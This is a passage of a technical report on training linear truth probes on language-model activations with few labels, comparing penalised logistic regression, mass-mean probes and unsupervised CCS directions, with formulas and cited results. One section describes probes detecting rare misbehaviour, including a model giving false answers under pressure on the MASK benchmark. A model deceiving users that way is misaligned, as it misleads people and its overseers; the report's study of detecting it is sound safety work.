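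Projecting activations onto the leading principal components may discard the information about truth. The L2 penalty has a similar but more gradual effect, limiting the probe's use of low-variance directions most but removing none. Kantamneni and colleagues tested both methods, using up to 100 components for the projection. With up to 1,024 labels, logistic regression was most often the best of their five methods.

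### Setting the penalty without validation labels

Someone with ten labels can't spare five to choose C. Tyagi and Heimersheim faced this with their few positive examples and simply fixed C at 1. The results of Sun and colleagues suggest a better default. Their probes read standardised activations from every layer at once, between 59,392 and 663,552 numbers per question, so at C = 0.0001 the product C × d was between 6 and 66. Taking C = 10/d stays inside that range. It is an extrapolation from 900 labels and a property other than truth, but it at least adjusts for the dimension. A procedure based on it needs no extra labels:

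1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each number from all the available statements outside the test set, labelled or not, and standardise.
2. Set C = 10/d, which is about 0.0024 for 4,096 dimensions.
3. Fit the probe with an unpenalised offset and equal total weight on the two classes.
4. Refit with C ten times larger and ten times smaller, and compare the three probes' verdicts on unlabelled statements. If they agree on nearly all of them, the choice of C hardly matters. If they often disagree, the labels haven't determined the probe, and more labels will help more than tuning.
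5. Keep C fixed as labels arrive. Software that averages the loss over statements instead of summing it needs a penalty of 1/(nC), which has to shrink as n grows. Gao and colleagues make this correction when they refit on training and validation data together.

With more than about a dozen labels, cross-validation within the training set is a reasonable alternative, preferably over a short list of values. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) chose among only four values, from 0.001 to 1, for probes with up to 49,164 inputs.

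### Measured label curves

*In-Context Probing* (Amini and Ciaramita, 2023) plots the performance of probes on FLAN-T5 models against the number of labels, from 0 to 200. On hate speech, a probe needed about 40 labels to match prompts that contained worked examples. On pairs of medical questions, the largest model's probe needed 40 labels if the input included task instructions and 80 if it didn't.

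Tillman and Mossing later found a similar benefit in GPT-4o when they probed whether its answers to SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, were correct. Adding a question about correctness after the answer and probing the last token improved AUROC most when labels were few. With enough training data, probes also did substantially better than asking the model directly. The added question means running the model on more text, but it reduces the number of labels needed without changing the fitting method.

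Sun and colleagues report one of the more detailed curves. Their probe predicts whether a model needs a tool, such as a calculator, to answer a question. They label each question by whether the model fails without the tool, so the property is close to the correctness of the model's own answer. The table gives the AUROC at each training size on 2,250 held-out questions.

| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
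| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 0.813 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.882 | 0.887 | 0.826 |
| 225 | 0.872 | 0.926 | 0.885 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.908 |
| 450 | 0.880 | 0.936 | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.916 |
| 675 | 0.888 | 0.943 | 0.920 | 0.949 | 0.948 | 0.931 |
| 900 | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.927 | 0.957 | 0.952 | 0.936 |

Going from 90 to 225 labels raised AUROC by 0.05 on average, and going from 225 to 900 added another 0.03. AUROC was still rising slightly at 900. With all 900 labels, a probe that read every layer did better than one that read only the middle or last layer (0.927 against 0.894 and 0.880 for Llama-3.1-8B). This suggests that extra dimensions do little harm under a strong penalty. Using every layer also means that no labels are needed to choose one.

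The same number of labels can give very different results across datasets. In the paper, probes for Qwen3-4B trained on 250 examples from existing question sets had an AUROC of 0.835 on TriviaQA but 0.640 on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. A probe trained only on the original tool questions did better on MuSiQue, with an AUROC of 0.695.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could reduce the need for labels when training data for probes on Gemma-2-9B was scarce. Adding sparse autoencoder probes to the standard methods gave no meaningful average improvement at any training size. One of the true/false datasets they used asks whether "asexual" correctly answers a question about binary fission. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. These probes could have helped if one feature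 already tracked truth, because a few labels might then have been enough to find it.

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* reports the most optimistic result for truth, with training on 10 examples per dataset working about as well as training on 800. However, Poulis and colleagues describe this work as training on over 40 datasets, so even 10 examples from each add up to more than 400 labels. The result shows that training on many different datasets can make up for having few examples from each, but not that ten labels in total are enough.

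### How a probe with too few labels fails

The first sign that a probe has too few labels is that its performance varies with which examples are drawn. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) trained a detector for false descriptions of images in the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B. With 50 labelled tokens per class, the detector's AUROC averaged 0.936 with a standard deviation of 0.026. With 100 per class, it averaged 0.943 with a standard deviation of 0.027, so doubling the labels didn't reduce the spread. Part of that spread comes from differences between the three test subsets, and three random seeds are too few to reveal a rare bad draw.

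Another symptom is a probe direction that changes with the training sample. Gao and colleagues refitted the probe 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the training data, and measured the absolute cosine similarity between the resulting directions (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular). Averaged over layers, the median similarity was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. Any two of these training sets shared about 80% of their statements, so directions from separate sets of labels would probably agree less.

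Two probes with dissimilar directions can still score statements similarly, because they may differ mainly along directions in which activations barely vary. With few labels, it is more useful to train one probe on each half of the labelled examples and correlate their scores on unlabelled statements. A low correlation means that at least one half was too small to determine the direction, but a high correlation could also mean that both probes track the same property other than truth.

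The third failure, overconfidence, can occur even when the verdicts are fairly accurate. Large weights push the probabilities of unseen statements towards 0 and 1 too. If a probe is right on 80% of new statements but its average confidence is 99%, it is badly overconfident, though its AUROC may be fine. The usual remedy is Platt scaling, which fits a new slope and offset to the scores using labelled statements, preferably ones the probe didn't train on. Of the probes that Bao and colleagues tested on MMLU and TriviaQA questions, a maximum-margin probe with Platt scaling had the best-calibrated probabilities.

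## Training a mass-mean probe, and choosing between it and logistic regression

The direction of a mass-mean probe is the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, so training it doesn't require choosing a penalty or deciding when to stop an optimiser. The noise in an average of a few activations is easy to calculate. For idealised data, we can therefore work out how the probe improves with more labels, which helps to explain when logistic regression should do better.

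### The plain formula and the correction

Let μ₁ be the average activation of the labelled true statements and μ₀ that of the false ones. The plain mass-mean direction is

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

and the score of a new activation is θ·h, with the threshold at the score of the midpoint, (μ₁ + μ₀)/2.

Marks and Tegmark also define a corrected version. Subtract from each activation the average of its own class, and let V be the covariance matrix of what remains. This is a d × d table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The corrected score is

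θᵀV⁻¹h

Multiplying by V⁻¹ turns the probe away from directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons other than truth. The result is the same as linear discriminant analysis, which Fisher published in 1936.

The correction matters when the model represents another property along a direction that isn't perpendicular to the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark illustrate this with a drawing, but a numerical example is easier to follow. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, averaging (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. The truth direction is then (1, 0). Another property, such as how famous the city is, moves activations along the diagonal (1, 1) with a standard deviation of 2, equally in both classes. Each number also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

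The plain probe uses only the first number, which the other property also affects, so it is right just 76% of the time. The corrected probe points almost exactly along (1, −1), so moving along the diagonal barely changes its score, and it is right over 99.9% of the time.

But (1, −1) is not the direction that represents truth. Adding it to an activation is the same as adding (2, 0), which turns an average false statement into an average true one, and then subtracting (1, 1), which changes the other property. So the best direction for classifying statements can differ from the best one for changing what the model treats as true. Logistic regression is trained to find the direction that classifies best. Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data from two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, it finds the corrected direction.

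This simple form of the correction doesn't work with few labels. For 4,096 dimensions, V has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from fewer than 4,098 labelled statements has no inverse. One option is to keep only the variances on the diagonal of V, which is nearly the same as standardising the activations and then using the plain formula. Two other options are to add a constant to the diagonal or to estimate V from unlabelled statements. Marks and Tegmark used the correction only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements.

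### Changing the model's answers

Marks and Tegmark tested which probe directions affect a model's output. They gave LLaMA-2 models a prompt with two Spanish translations marked "TRUE" or "FALSE" and a third for the model to label. When the third was false, they added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of that translation, and when it was true, they subtracted the direction. An effect of 0 means the answer didn't change. An effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labelled true ones true, or labelled true statements false as confidently as it labelled false ones false.

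| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
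| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mass-mean and logistic regression probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model the mass-mean directions had a much larger effect on whether the model judged a statement true or false. In the 70B model this advantage was smaller, and the logistic regression directions were slightly better at changing the model's judgment from true to false.

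Some of the advantage may come from step size. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own scores, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one. For a mass-mean probe, this step is all of θ. For any other linear probe, it is the projection of θ onto the probe's direction, which is shorter. Comparing the probes with steps of equal length would separate the two explanations.

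The last two rows are also a reason to interpret the steering effects cautiously. Those probes learned to separate likely from unlikely final words in nonfactual text, rather than true from false statements, yet the mass-mean direction still had a large effect in the 13B model. Among the Spanish statements, truth and the probability of the text correlate at 0.95, so some of the steering effect may come from plausibility rather than truth.

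Such differences do affect the outputs of newer models as well. *How Context Shapes Truth* reports that steering along true-minus-false differences reliably flipped the outputs of four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The paper also compares each difference computed with a relevant passage in the prompt to the same difference computed without it. The two were almost perpendicular in early layers and most similar in the middle layers, but never the same. Part of the angle is probably noise, since the paper compares differences for single statements rather than averages. Still, it is safer to label statements in the same kind of prompt that the probe will be used on.

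### A label curve for Gaussian classes

Suppose the activations for true and false statements form two spherical Gaussian clouds, with centres a distance D apart and a standard deviation of s in every direction. We have n labelled statements, half of them true.

Each number in μ₁ is an average over n/2 activations, so its variance is 2s²/n. The same goes for μ₀, so each number in θ has a variance of 4s²/n. This means that θ is the true difference, with squared length D², plus a random vector with a squared length of about 4ds²/n. In many dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. By Pythagoras, the cosine of the angle between θ and the true direction satisfies

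cos² ≈ D²/(D² + 4ds²/n)

Along the estimated direction the centres are D·cos apart, and the standard deviation is still s. With the threshold halfway between them,

accuracy ≈ Φ(D·cos/2s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, give the general version of this second formula, which covers any linear classifier and any shared covariance.

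The table uses D = 4 and s = 1. The ceiling, with the direction known exactly, is then Φ(2), or 97.7%.

| Labels | Cosine, d = 4,096 | Accuracy, d = 4,096 | Accuracy, d = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.10 | 58% | 91% |
| 30 | 0.17 | 63% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 72% | 97% |
| 300 | 0.48 | 83% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 92% | 98% |

The d = 50 column is for activations that still have 4,096 numbers but vary by s in only 50 directions and hardly at all in the rest. This is the simplest case of an effective dimension of 50.

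Solving for n gives the label budget for a target accuracy a. If r = D/2s and z is the value for which Φ(z) = a, then

n ≈ dz²/(r²(r² − z²))

When the distance D between the classes is 4, 90% accuracy takes about 713 labels in 4,096 dimensions and 9 in 50 dimensions, while 95% accuracy takes about 2,140 and 26. The number of labels is proportional to the number of dimensions d, but it depends even more strongly on D. With D = 8, 90% accuracy in 4,096 dimensions takes about 29 labels.

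The threshold is a smaller problem here than the direction. With 10 labels and 50 dimensions, using the midpoint estimated from the labelled statements instead of the midpoint between the true centres lowers accuracy by about 1 point. Accuracy typically varies by about 2 points either way depending on which statements are drawn.

### What real activations violate

If the classes are truly spherical, ten labels are far too few, as the first accuracy column shows. Real probes do much better than the spherical formula predicts. Sun and colleagues' probes took at least 59,392 numbers per question as input and reached an AUROC of 0.81 or more with 90 labels, whereas the formula gives 0.59 for D = 4s. Their activations must therefore vary in far fewer directions than they have numbers, or their classes must be much more than 4s apart.

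Unequal variances can also lower accuracy. Noise in a high-variance direction both tilts θ and disturbs the score of each new statement. With 50 dimensions and 10 labels, adding one direction unrelated to truth with a standard deviation of 5 lowers average accuracy from 91% to about 75%, and individual draws range from about 60% to 90%. A salient feature can have this effect even if it has no real correlation with truth, because ten statements rarely balance it perfectly.

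A low effective dimension therefore does not always mean that a probe needs few labels. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* presents a theory in which high-dimensional classes are easier to learn from a few examples. It measures dimension by the participation ratio, which is the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. The apparent conflict with the table comes from what each holds fixed. The theory compares classes with the same total variance, so more directions means less variance in each, whereas the table keeps the variance in each direction the same, so more directions means more noise in total. Predicting a label count from an effective dimension also requires knowing how far apart the classes are relative to the noise in those directions.

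The classes may also differ in spread. False statements might vary more than true ones because a statement can be false in many ways. A threshold at the midpoint assigns each statement to the class with the nearer average. The average of the more variable class is noisier, which puts it farther from every new activation, so the probe assigns too many members of that class to the other one. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* gives a version of the theory in which this bias is inversely proportional to the number of labels per class.

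The formula also assumes that the labelled statements are independent and that the test statements come from the same two clouds. Ten statements about Paris give less information than ten about different cities. If each topic has its own two clouds, the probe can learn a direction that works only for the topics it has seen.

### Logistic regression with a very strong penalty

A mass-mean probe and a logistic probe are less different than their names suggest. When scores are small, the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)) is close to ln 2 − z/2 + z²/8. Putting this into the penalised loss J, with balanced and centred data, gives a direction proportional to

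(I + cV)⁻¹θ, with c = Cn/4

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and V is the within-class covariance of the labelled activations. As C approaches zero, cV vanishes and the formula gives θ, the plain mass-mean direction. As C grows, the result moves towards V⁻¹θ, the corrected direction. A penalised logistic probe is therefore roughly a mass-mean probe with a partial correction, and C sets the amount of correction.

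In the two-number example, c equals 1 with 100 labels and C = 0.04. The probe is then about 97% accurate, compared with 76% for the plain direction and over 99.9% for the full correction. The approximation fails when the penalty is very weak, because scores are then large and the fit depends mostly on the few statements nearest the boundary.

With very few labels, logistic regression can find nearly the same direction as the mass-mean probe, with or without a penalty. In 4,096 dimensions, the inner product of two unrelated standardised activations is typically about 1/64 of their squared length, so the probe can fit each label almost independently of the others. Every statement then gets nearly the same weight, and equal weights produce the mass-mean direction. Wang and Thrampoulidis prove a related result for spherical classes. If the dimension d is large enough relative to the number of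 labels n, every training point lies exactly on the margin of the maximum-margin separator, to which unpenalised logistic regression converges. The first of their two sufficient conditions, d > 10n ln n + n − 1, holds for up to 89 labels in 4,096 dimensions. The second limits the distance between the classes.

For balanced Gaussian classes, the best penalty on the squared length of w is infinitely strong at every ratio of labels to dimensions. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) summarises this result from *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture* (2020). The result is for the squared and hinge losses, but their strong-penalty limit is the same average as for logistic regression. This makes sense because if all directions are equally noisy, there is nothing to correct, and any attempt adds error.

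This changes when one direction dominates the variance. Wang and Thrampoulidis analysed squared-loss classifiers for such data, with the signal in a different direction. In their error bound, the noise from the dominant direction is small when the penalty is weak and returns to full size as the penalty grows. They found cases where using no penalty was best.

A study that compares a mass-mean probe with a logistic probe at C = 1 partly compares two penalty strengths. If the mass-mean probe wins with 20 labels, a logistic probe with a stronger penalty (a smaller C) might have done as well. A fair test tunes C over a range that includes values small enough for the two probes' directions to coincide.

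### The crossover that theory predicts

The usual argument for averaging when labels are scarce goes back to *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001), which compared logistic regression with naive Bayes. Naive Bayes is a generative classifier, meaning it models how each class is distributed and derives a boundary from that. It treats the features as independent within each class. Logistic regression is discriminative, meaning it fits the boundary directly. For continuous features, Ng and Jordan's version of naive Bayes has the same direction as a mass-mean probe with the diagonal correction.

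They proved that logistic regression eventually has an error at least as low as that of naive Bayes, but may need a number of labels proportional to d to get there. Naive Bayes can approach its final error with a number proportional to log d, so it should be ahead at first and logistic regression should be ahead later. They tested this on 15 small datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits for each, and mostly found this pattern. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, which they attribute to a lack of data.

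The log d result differs from the Gaussian label curve, in which the label count is proportional to d, because the two rest on different assumptions about what extra dimensions add. Ng and Jordan assume that a fixed fraction of the features differ between the classes by at least a fixed amount, so D² grows in proportion to d, and d cancels out of the formula for cos². In the table above, D stays at 4 and extra dimensions add only noise. The table is the better guide if truth affects a few directions and the rest carry topic and grammar.

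Their logistic regression was also weaker than a well-tuned probe. It had no penalty, and when many boundaries separated the training data perfectly, they picked one at random. Many boundaries usually do separate a truth probe's training data, because there are fewer labelled examples than dimensions. Regularisation is central when probing activations, because a strong penalty makes logistic regression behave much like the averaging method, though they describe it as largely a separate question.

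Later tests give the crossover mixed support. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, reran the 15 datasets and concluded that the crossover may not be reliable, though they found it on the eight continuous datasets with the diagonal correction. The full correction did worse than the diagonal one with few labels and better with many. None of these datasets had more than 60 features, and Xue and Titterington plotted results only where labels outnumbered features, so their results are little evidence about 10 labels in 4,096 dimensions.

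Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, came closer to the setting of a truth probe by training naive Bayes and logistic regression on frozen features from seven pretrained vision models, using two image datasets. Naive Bayes approached its final error faster in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, but it beat logistic regression at small training sizes in only about half of them. The crossover appeared on both datasets for the three models trained on labelled or captioned images, but rarely for the four trained on images alone. Language models, like those four, learn mainly without labels, although the analogy with vision is loose.

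Zheng and colleagues set the penalty for logistic regression using the full training data and then reduced the number of examples. This probably favours naive Bayes at small sizes, where a stronger penalty might have helped logistic regression. A classifier can also converge quickly because its final accuracy is low, like the plain probe that levels off at 76% in the two-number example.

### A few positive examples and many negative ones

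In the closest experiment on language-model activations, Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether a probe could learn to detect rare misbehaviour from a few confirmed cases. They varied the number of positive examples from 1 to 150 and paired them with either an equal number of negatives or a large, fixed set of negatives.

The first task was to detect spam from Gemma-2-9B's activations on emails, with 1,750 negatives in the lopsided condition. The second used activations from layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on MASK, a benchmark in which a model is asked a factual question neutrally and then pressured to give a false answer. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only cases where the model knew the right answer, which left 340 negatives in the lopsided condition. They tested every probe on balanced data, comparing 13 probe designs, including logistic probes, with several ways of combining activations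 across tokens.

The table shows the average gain from the extra negatives across the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positives that a probe flags when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of negatives. Results on the text messages show how well the email probes transfer.

| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
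| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The Gaussian model predicts this pattern. With k positives and m negatives, each number in θ has a variance of s²(1/k + 1/m). This is 2s²/k when m equals k, and it falls to s²/k with unlimited negatives, the same as if both classes had been doubled. For D = 4, s = 1 and 50 dimensions, unlimited negatives raise accuracy from 91% to 94% with 5 positives, but only from 97.0% to 97.4% with 50. So extra negatives help at most as much as doubling both classes, unless they also help the probe learn which directions to ignore. The losses on text messages suggest that some of what the probes learned from ordinary emails was specific to emails.

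Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write additional spam from the real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the real examples. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse overall. The probe based on class averages got much worse, plausibly because near-copies pull its average towards themselves. In a separate test on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models tended to need fewer positives, though not at every increase in size.

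Tyagi and Heimersheim's averaging probe measures the cosine between an activation and each class average, then takes the difference. This is the same as scaling both averages and the new activation to length 1 before applying the mass-mean formula. If the two class averages are equally long, this probe and a mass-mean probe have the same direction, but dividing by the length of each new activation can still change the ranking. With one positive and 1,750 negatives, the averages may well differ in length, because averaging cancels noise only in the negative class. They suggest testing the mass-mean probe in future work.

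Neither task tests whether statements are true. Spam is a type of text, and a dishonest answer in MASK is one that contradicts what the model says without pressure. A probe trained on MASK might therefore detect the pressure or the model's compliance instead of falsehood. The study is good evidence that lopsided data can help when positives are scarce, but not that ten labels are enough for a truth probe.

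### Which probe to use

With fewer than about a dozen labels, a plain mass-mean probe on standardised activations is the best default for classification. It needs no tuning, and a strongly penalised logistic probe would usually have a similar direction.

With about a dozen to a few hundred labels, it is better to compare the mass-mean probe with logistic probes at several penalties by cross-validation. If the scores are close, the mass-mean probe is the safer choice, because small validation folds often favour a setting by luck. If a weaker penalty scores clearly better, that suggests high-variance directions are distorting θ and correcting for them is worth the added noise.

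With several hundred labels or more, logistic regression should usually be more accurate than a mass-mean probe on statements like those in the training set, because it has enough data to learn which directions to discount. The number of labels it needs to overtake the mass-mean probe depends on the data. If the classes are far apart relative to the noise, both methods may be close to their maximum accuracy after 30 labels, and the choice makes little difference.

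If one class is much easier to label, the probe should be trained on all of that class's examples, even if this leaves the classes unequal in size. A mass-mean probe only requires averaging each class separately. With logistic regression, the examples should also be weighted so that each class has the same total weight in the loss.

The probe's purpose can matter more than the number of labels. For steering a model's answers, the plain mass-mean direction is the better starting point at any number of labels, because steering along a logistic direction may also change other properties. The plain version is also safer than the corrected one for statements on new topics, because the correction uses a covariance that describes only the training topics. In the larger models Marks and Tegmark tested, the plain version transferred about as well as logistic regression.

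## Picking a direction from unsupervised candidates with a few labels

An unsupervised method can find one or more candidate directions from unlabelled statements. A few labels can then show which end of a direction corresponds to true statements, or which of several candidates to use. Orienting a direction takes one bit of information and choosing among 1,024 candidates takes ten, so this could require far fewer labels than fitting a direction's 4,095 free parameters.

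Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, made the best-known argument for this approach. He argued that information about whether earlier text is true helps to predict later text, so training should give a language model an internal feature that tracks truth. Few other features should satisfy the same logical constraints, such as taking opposite values for a statement and its negation. Burns expected a search for consistent features to find only a handful, perhaps one for what is true and another for what a human would say. Picking out the right one would then take only "a small number of remaining bits", which Burns guessed to be one to three. Fabien Roger quotes and tests this claim in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023).

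The argument fails if none of the candidates is accurate, or if a label provides much less than one bit of information. A very long list of candidates is a smaller problem.

### How accurate the CCS directions are

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering reviews, news topics, entailment, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), balanced the two answers and used 60% of the examples for unlabelled training. They ran CCS ten times per training set and kept the run with the lowest loss.

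The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the datasets and about nine prompts per dataset. Two simpler methods also use contrast pairs. "Top component" takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. "Two clusters" looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups. The zero-shot figures include the adjustment that makes each answer equally common.

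| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Top component | Two clusters | Logistic probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.4 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 79.0 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 83.7 |

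CCS scored 8 to 18 points below the logistic probe on every model. These figures already use the better of the two orientations, so using labels only to orient the direction can't close the gap.

The simpler methods come within about a point of CCS on average, so most of the performance seems to come from the contrast pairs rather than from the CCS loss. Some algebra helps to explain this. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the centred scores of the two versions in a pair. The variance that the top component maximises is

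average of (s⁺ − s⁻)² = average of (s⁺)² + average of (s⁻)² − 2 × average of s⁺s⁻

This quantity is large when the scores are far from zero and have opposite signs for the two versions. These conditions roughly match the confidence and consistency that CCS optimizes for.

Burns and colleagues plotted results against k, the number of unlabelled pairs, and with few pairs the results varied a lot between datasets. k probably understates the amount of unlabelled text used. CCS subtracts an average from each activation, which would leave only zeros with one pair, so the averages presumably came from more than k pairs.

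### Orienting one direction

The simplest way to orient a direction is a majority vote. Compare its verdicts with m labels, where m is odd, and reverse the direction if it gets most of them wrong. If its accuracy in the correct orientation is a, and the labelled statements are a random sample, the vote picks the wrong orientation with probability

Σ C(m, i) aⁱ(1 − a)^(m−i), summed from i = 0 to (m − 1)/2

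where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i statements out of m.

| Accuracy of the direction | 1 label | 5 labels | 9 labels | 15 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 32% | 27% | 21% |
| 71% | 29% | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| 80% | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

Five labels are enough for a direction that is 90% accurate, since the vote then fails about 1% of the time. For a direction with the average CCS accuracy of 71%, the vote still fails about 9% of the time with nine labels, and it takes 15 to get the failure rate below 5%. At GPT-J's accuracy of 61.7%, getting below 5% takes nearly 50 labels.

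An average accuracy of 71% can come from very different results across datasets. If a direction scores 95% on one dataset and 50% on another, a few labels are easily enough to determine which end of it means "true" on the first, while either choice gives 50% on the second.

A wrong orientation turns 71% accuracy into 29%. Nine labels give the right orientation 91% of the time, so the average accuracy over many draws is 0.91 × 71% + 0.09 × 29%, or about 67%. More labels bring this average closer to 71% but never above it, so it can't come within 5 points of the supervised ceiling of 83.7%.

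An orientation chosen with labels from one dataset can be wrong for another. The probes of Poulis and colleagues, for example, ranked negated statements almost perfectly in reverse. It is therefore safer to label a few statements of each form, including negated ones. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon reviews, it averaged 71.8% across datasets, slightly better than training on each dataset separately. But they chose the orientation again for each test set, so this doesn't show that the orientation transfers. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, check CCS probes for consistency under negation in 16 models, though with harmful and safe statements rather than true and false ones.

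### Choosing among several candidates

Suppose one of K candidates is always right and each of the others is right half the time. A label on a random statement eliminates, on average, half of the wrong candidates that remain. After n labels, the chance that any wrong candidate survives is at most K/2ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = log₂(K/0.05)

For 20 candidates this is 8.6, so nine labels suffice. A thousand candidates need 15 labels and a million need 25. If the candidates' orientations are also unknown, each counts as two candidates, which adds one label. Under these assumptions, Burns's argument works even if the number of candidates is very large.

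When no candidate is perfect, elimination doesn't work, because the best candidate will sooner or later get a label wrong. One way round this is to estimate every candidate's accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of labels needed for all K estimates to be within ε of the truth with 95% confidence:

n = ln(2K/0.05)/(2ε²)

For 20 candidates and ε = 0.1, this is about 330 labels. Even then, the candidate with the highest estimate could be 20 points worse than the best one, if its estimate is 10 points too high and the best one's is 10 points too low. Increasing the number of candidates to 1,000 raises the number of labels only to 530, while keeping 20 candidates and halving ε to 0.05 raises it to about 1,340.

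Hoeffding's inequality gives a worst-case bound, so fewer labels are often enough. But with 330 labels, one could train a logistic probe directly. Choosing among candidates saves labels mainly when one candidate is far better than the rest.

### Why a label is usually worth less than a bit

A true/false label carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Suppose again that one candidate is perfect. If half of the remaining candidates classify a statement as true and half as false, its label eliminates half of them and carries a full bit. If nine in ten agree, the label carries 0.47 bits on average. If they all agree, the label doesn't help choose between them.

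Errors also reduce the information in a label. If a direction has accuracy a, one label carries this many bits about its orientation:

1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

This is 0.53 bits at 90% accuracy but only 0.13 at 71%. A single bit of orientation can therefore take 15 labels.

Labelling only the statements on which candidates disagree avoids some of this waste. One can find these statements without labels by running every candidate on a large unlabelled pool and comparing their classifications. Suppose one of 20 candidates is perfect. If each labelled statement splits the remaining candidates as evenly as possible, five labels identify the perfect one with certainty, whereas nine labels on randomly chosen statements leave a 5% risk of failure. However, a single labelling mistake would eliminate the perfect candidate, so it is worth labelling a few more statements to confirm the winner.

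The saving can be larger when the candidates are similar. Suppose one direction is 90% accurate and another is 80% accurate. They agree on 86% of statements, only the first is right on 12%, and only the second is right on 2%. Five labelled disputed statements are enough to pick the better direction about 98% of the time. With random labelling, it takes about 36 labels to get five disputed statements. But labels on disputed statements don't measure overall accuracy, because both candidates could be wrong on statements where they agree.

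### Random directions

Roger tested CCS on UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering, and GPT-J, a model trained only to predict text. The experiments used ten random seeds and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Roger also measured the accuracy of the random directions from which CCS starts, before any training. On some easy datasets, these directions averaged 75% accuracy when the test labels were used to choose the better orientation.

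Burns accepted this baseline but disputed Roger's claim that CCS doesn't beat it by a huge margin, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth. Burns also doubted that random directions would do so well on most models and datasets, because UnifiedQA's training probably makes truth unusually prominent.

The Gaussian model from the previous section shows how prominent it would have to be. Let f be the fraction of the variance in contrast-pair differences that comes from truth, and suppose that the rest is spread evenly over many directions. The average accuracy of a random direction, in its better orientation, is then

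½ + arcsin(√f)/π

An average accuracy of 75% requires f to be one half, which means that truth accounts for half the variance. The table also gives the typical accuracy of the best of 20 and the best of 1,000 random directions.

| Variance due to truth | Average direction | Best of 20 | Best of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 53% | 58% | 63% |
| 10% | 60% | 76% | 87% |
| 50% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |

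When truth accounts for half the variance, a researcher could use labels to pick an excellent probe from 20 random directions, but the top component would be a good probe without any labels. When truth accounts for 1%, even the best of a thousand random directions is poor. Random draws are therefore useful as a baseline but rarely a good source of candidates.

### Twenty orthogonal directions

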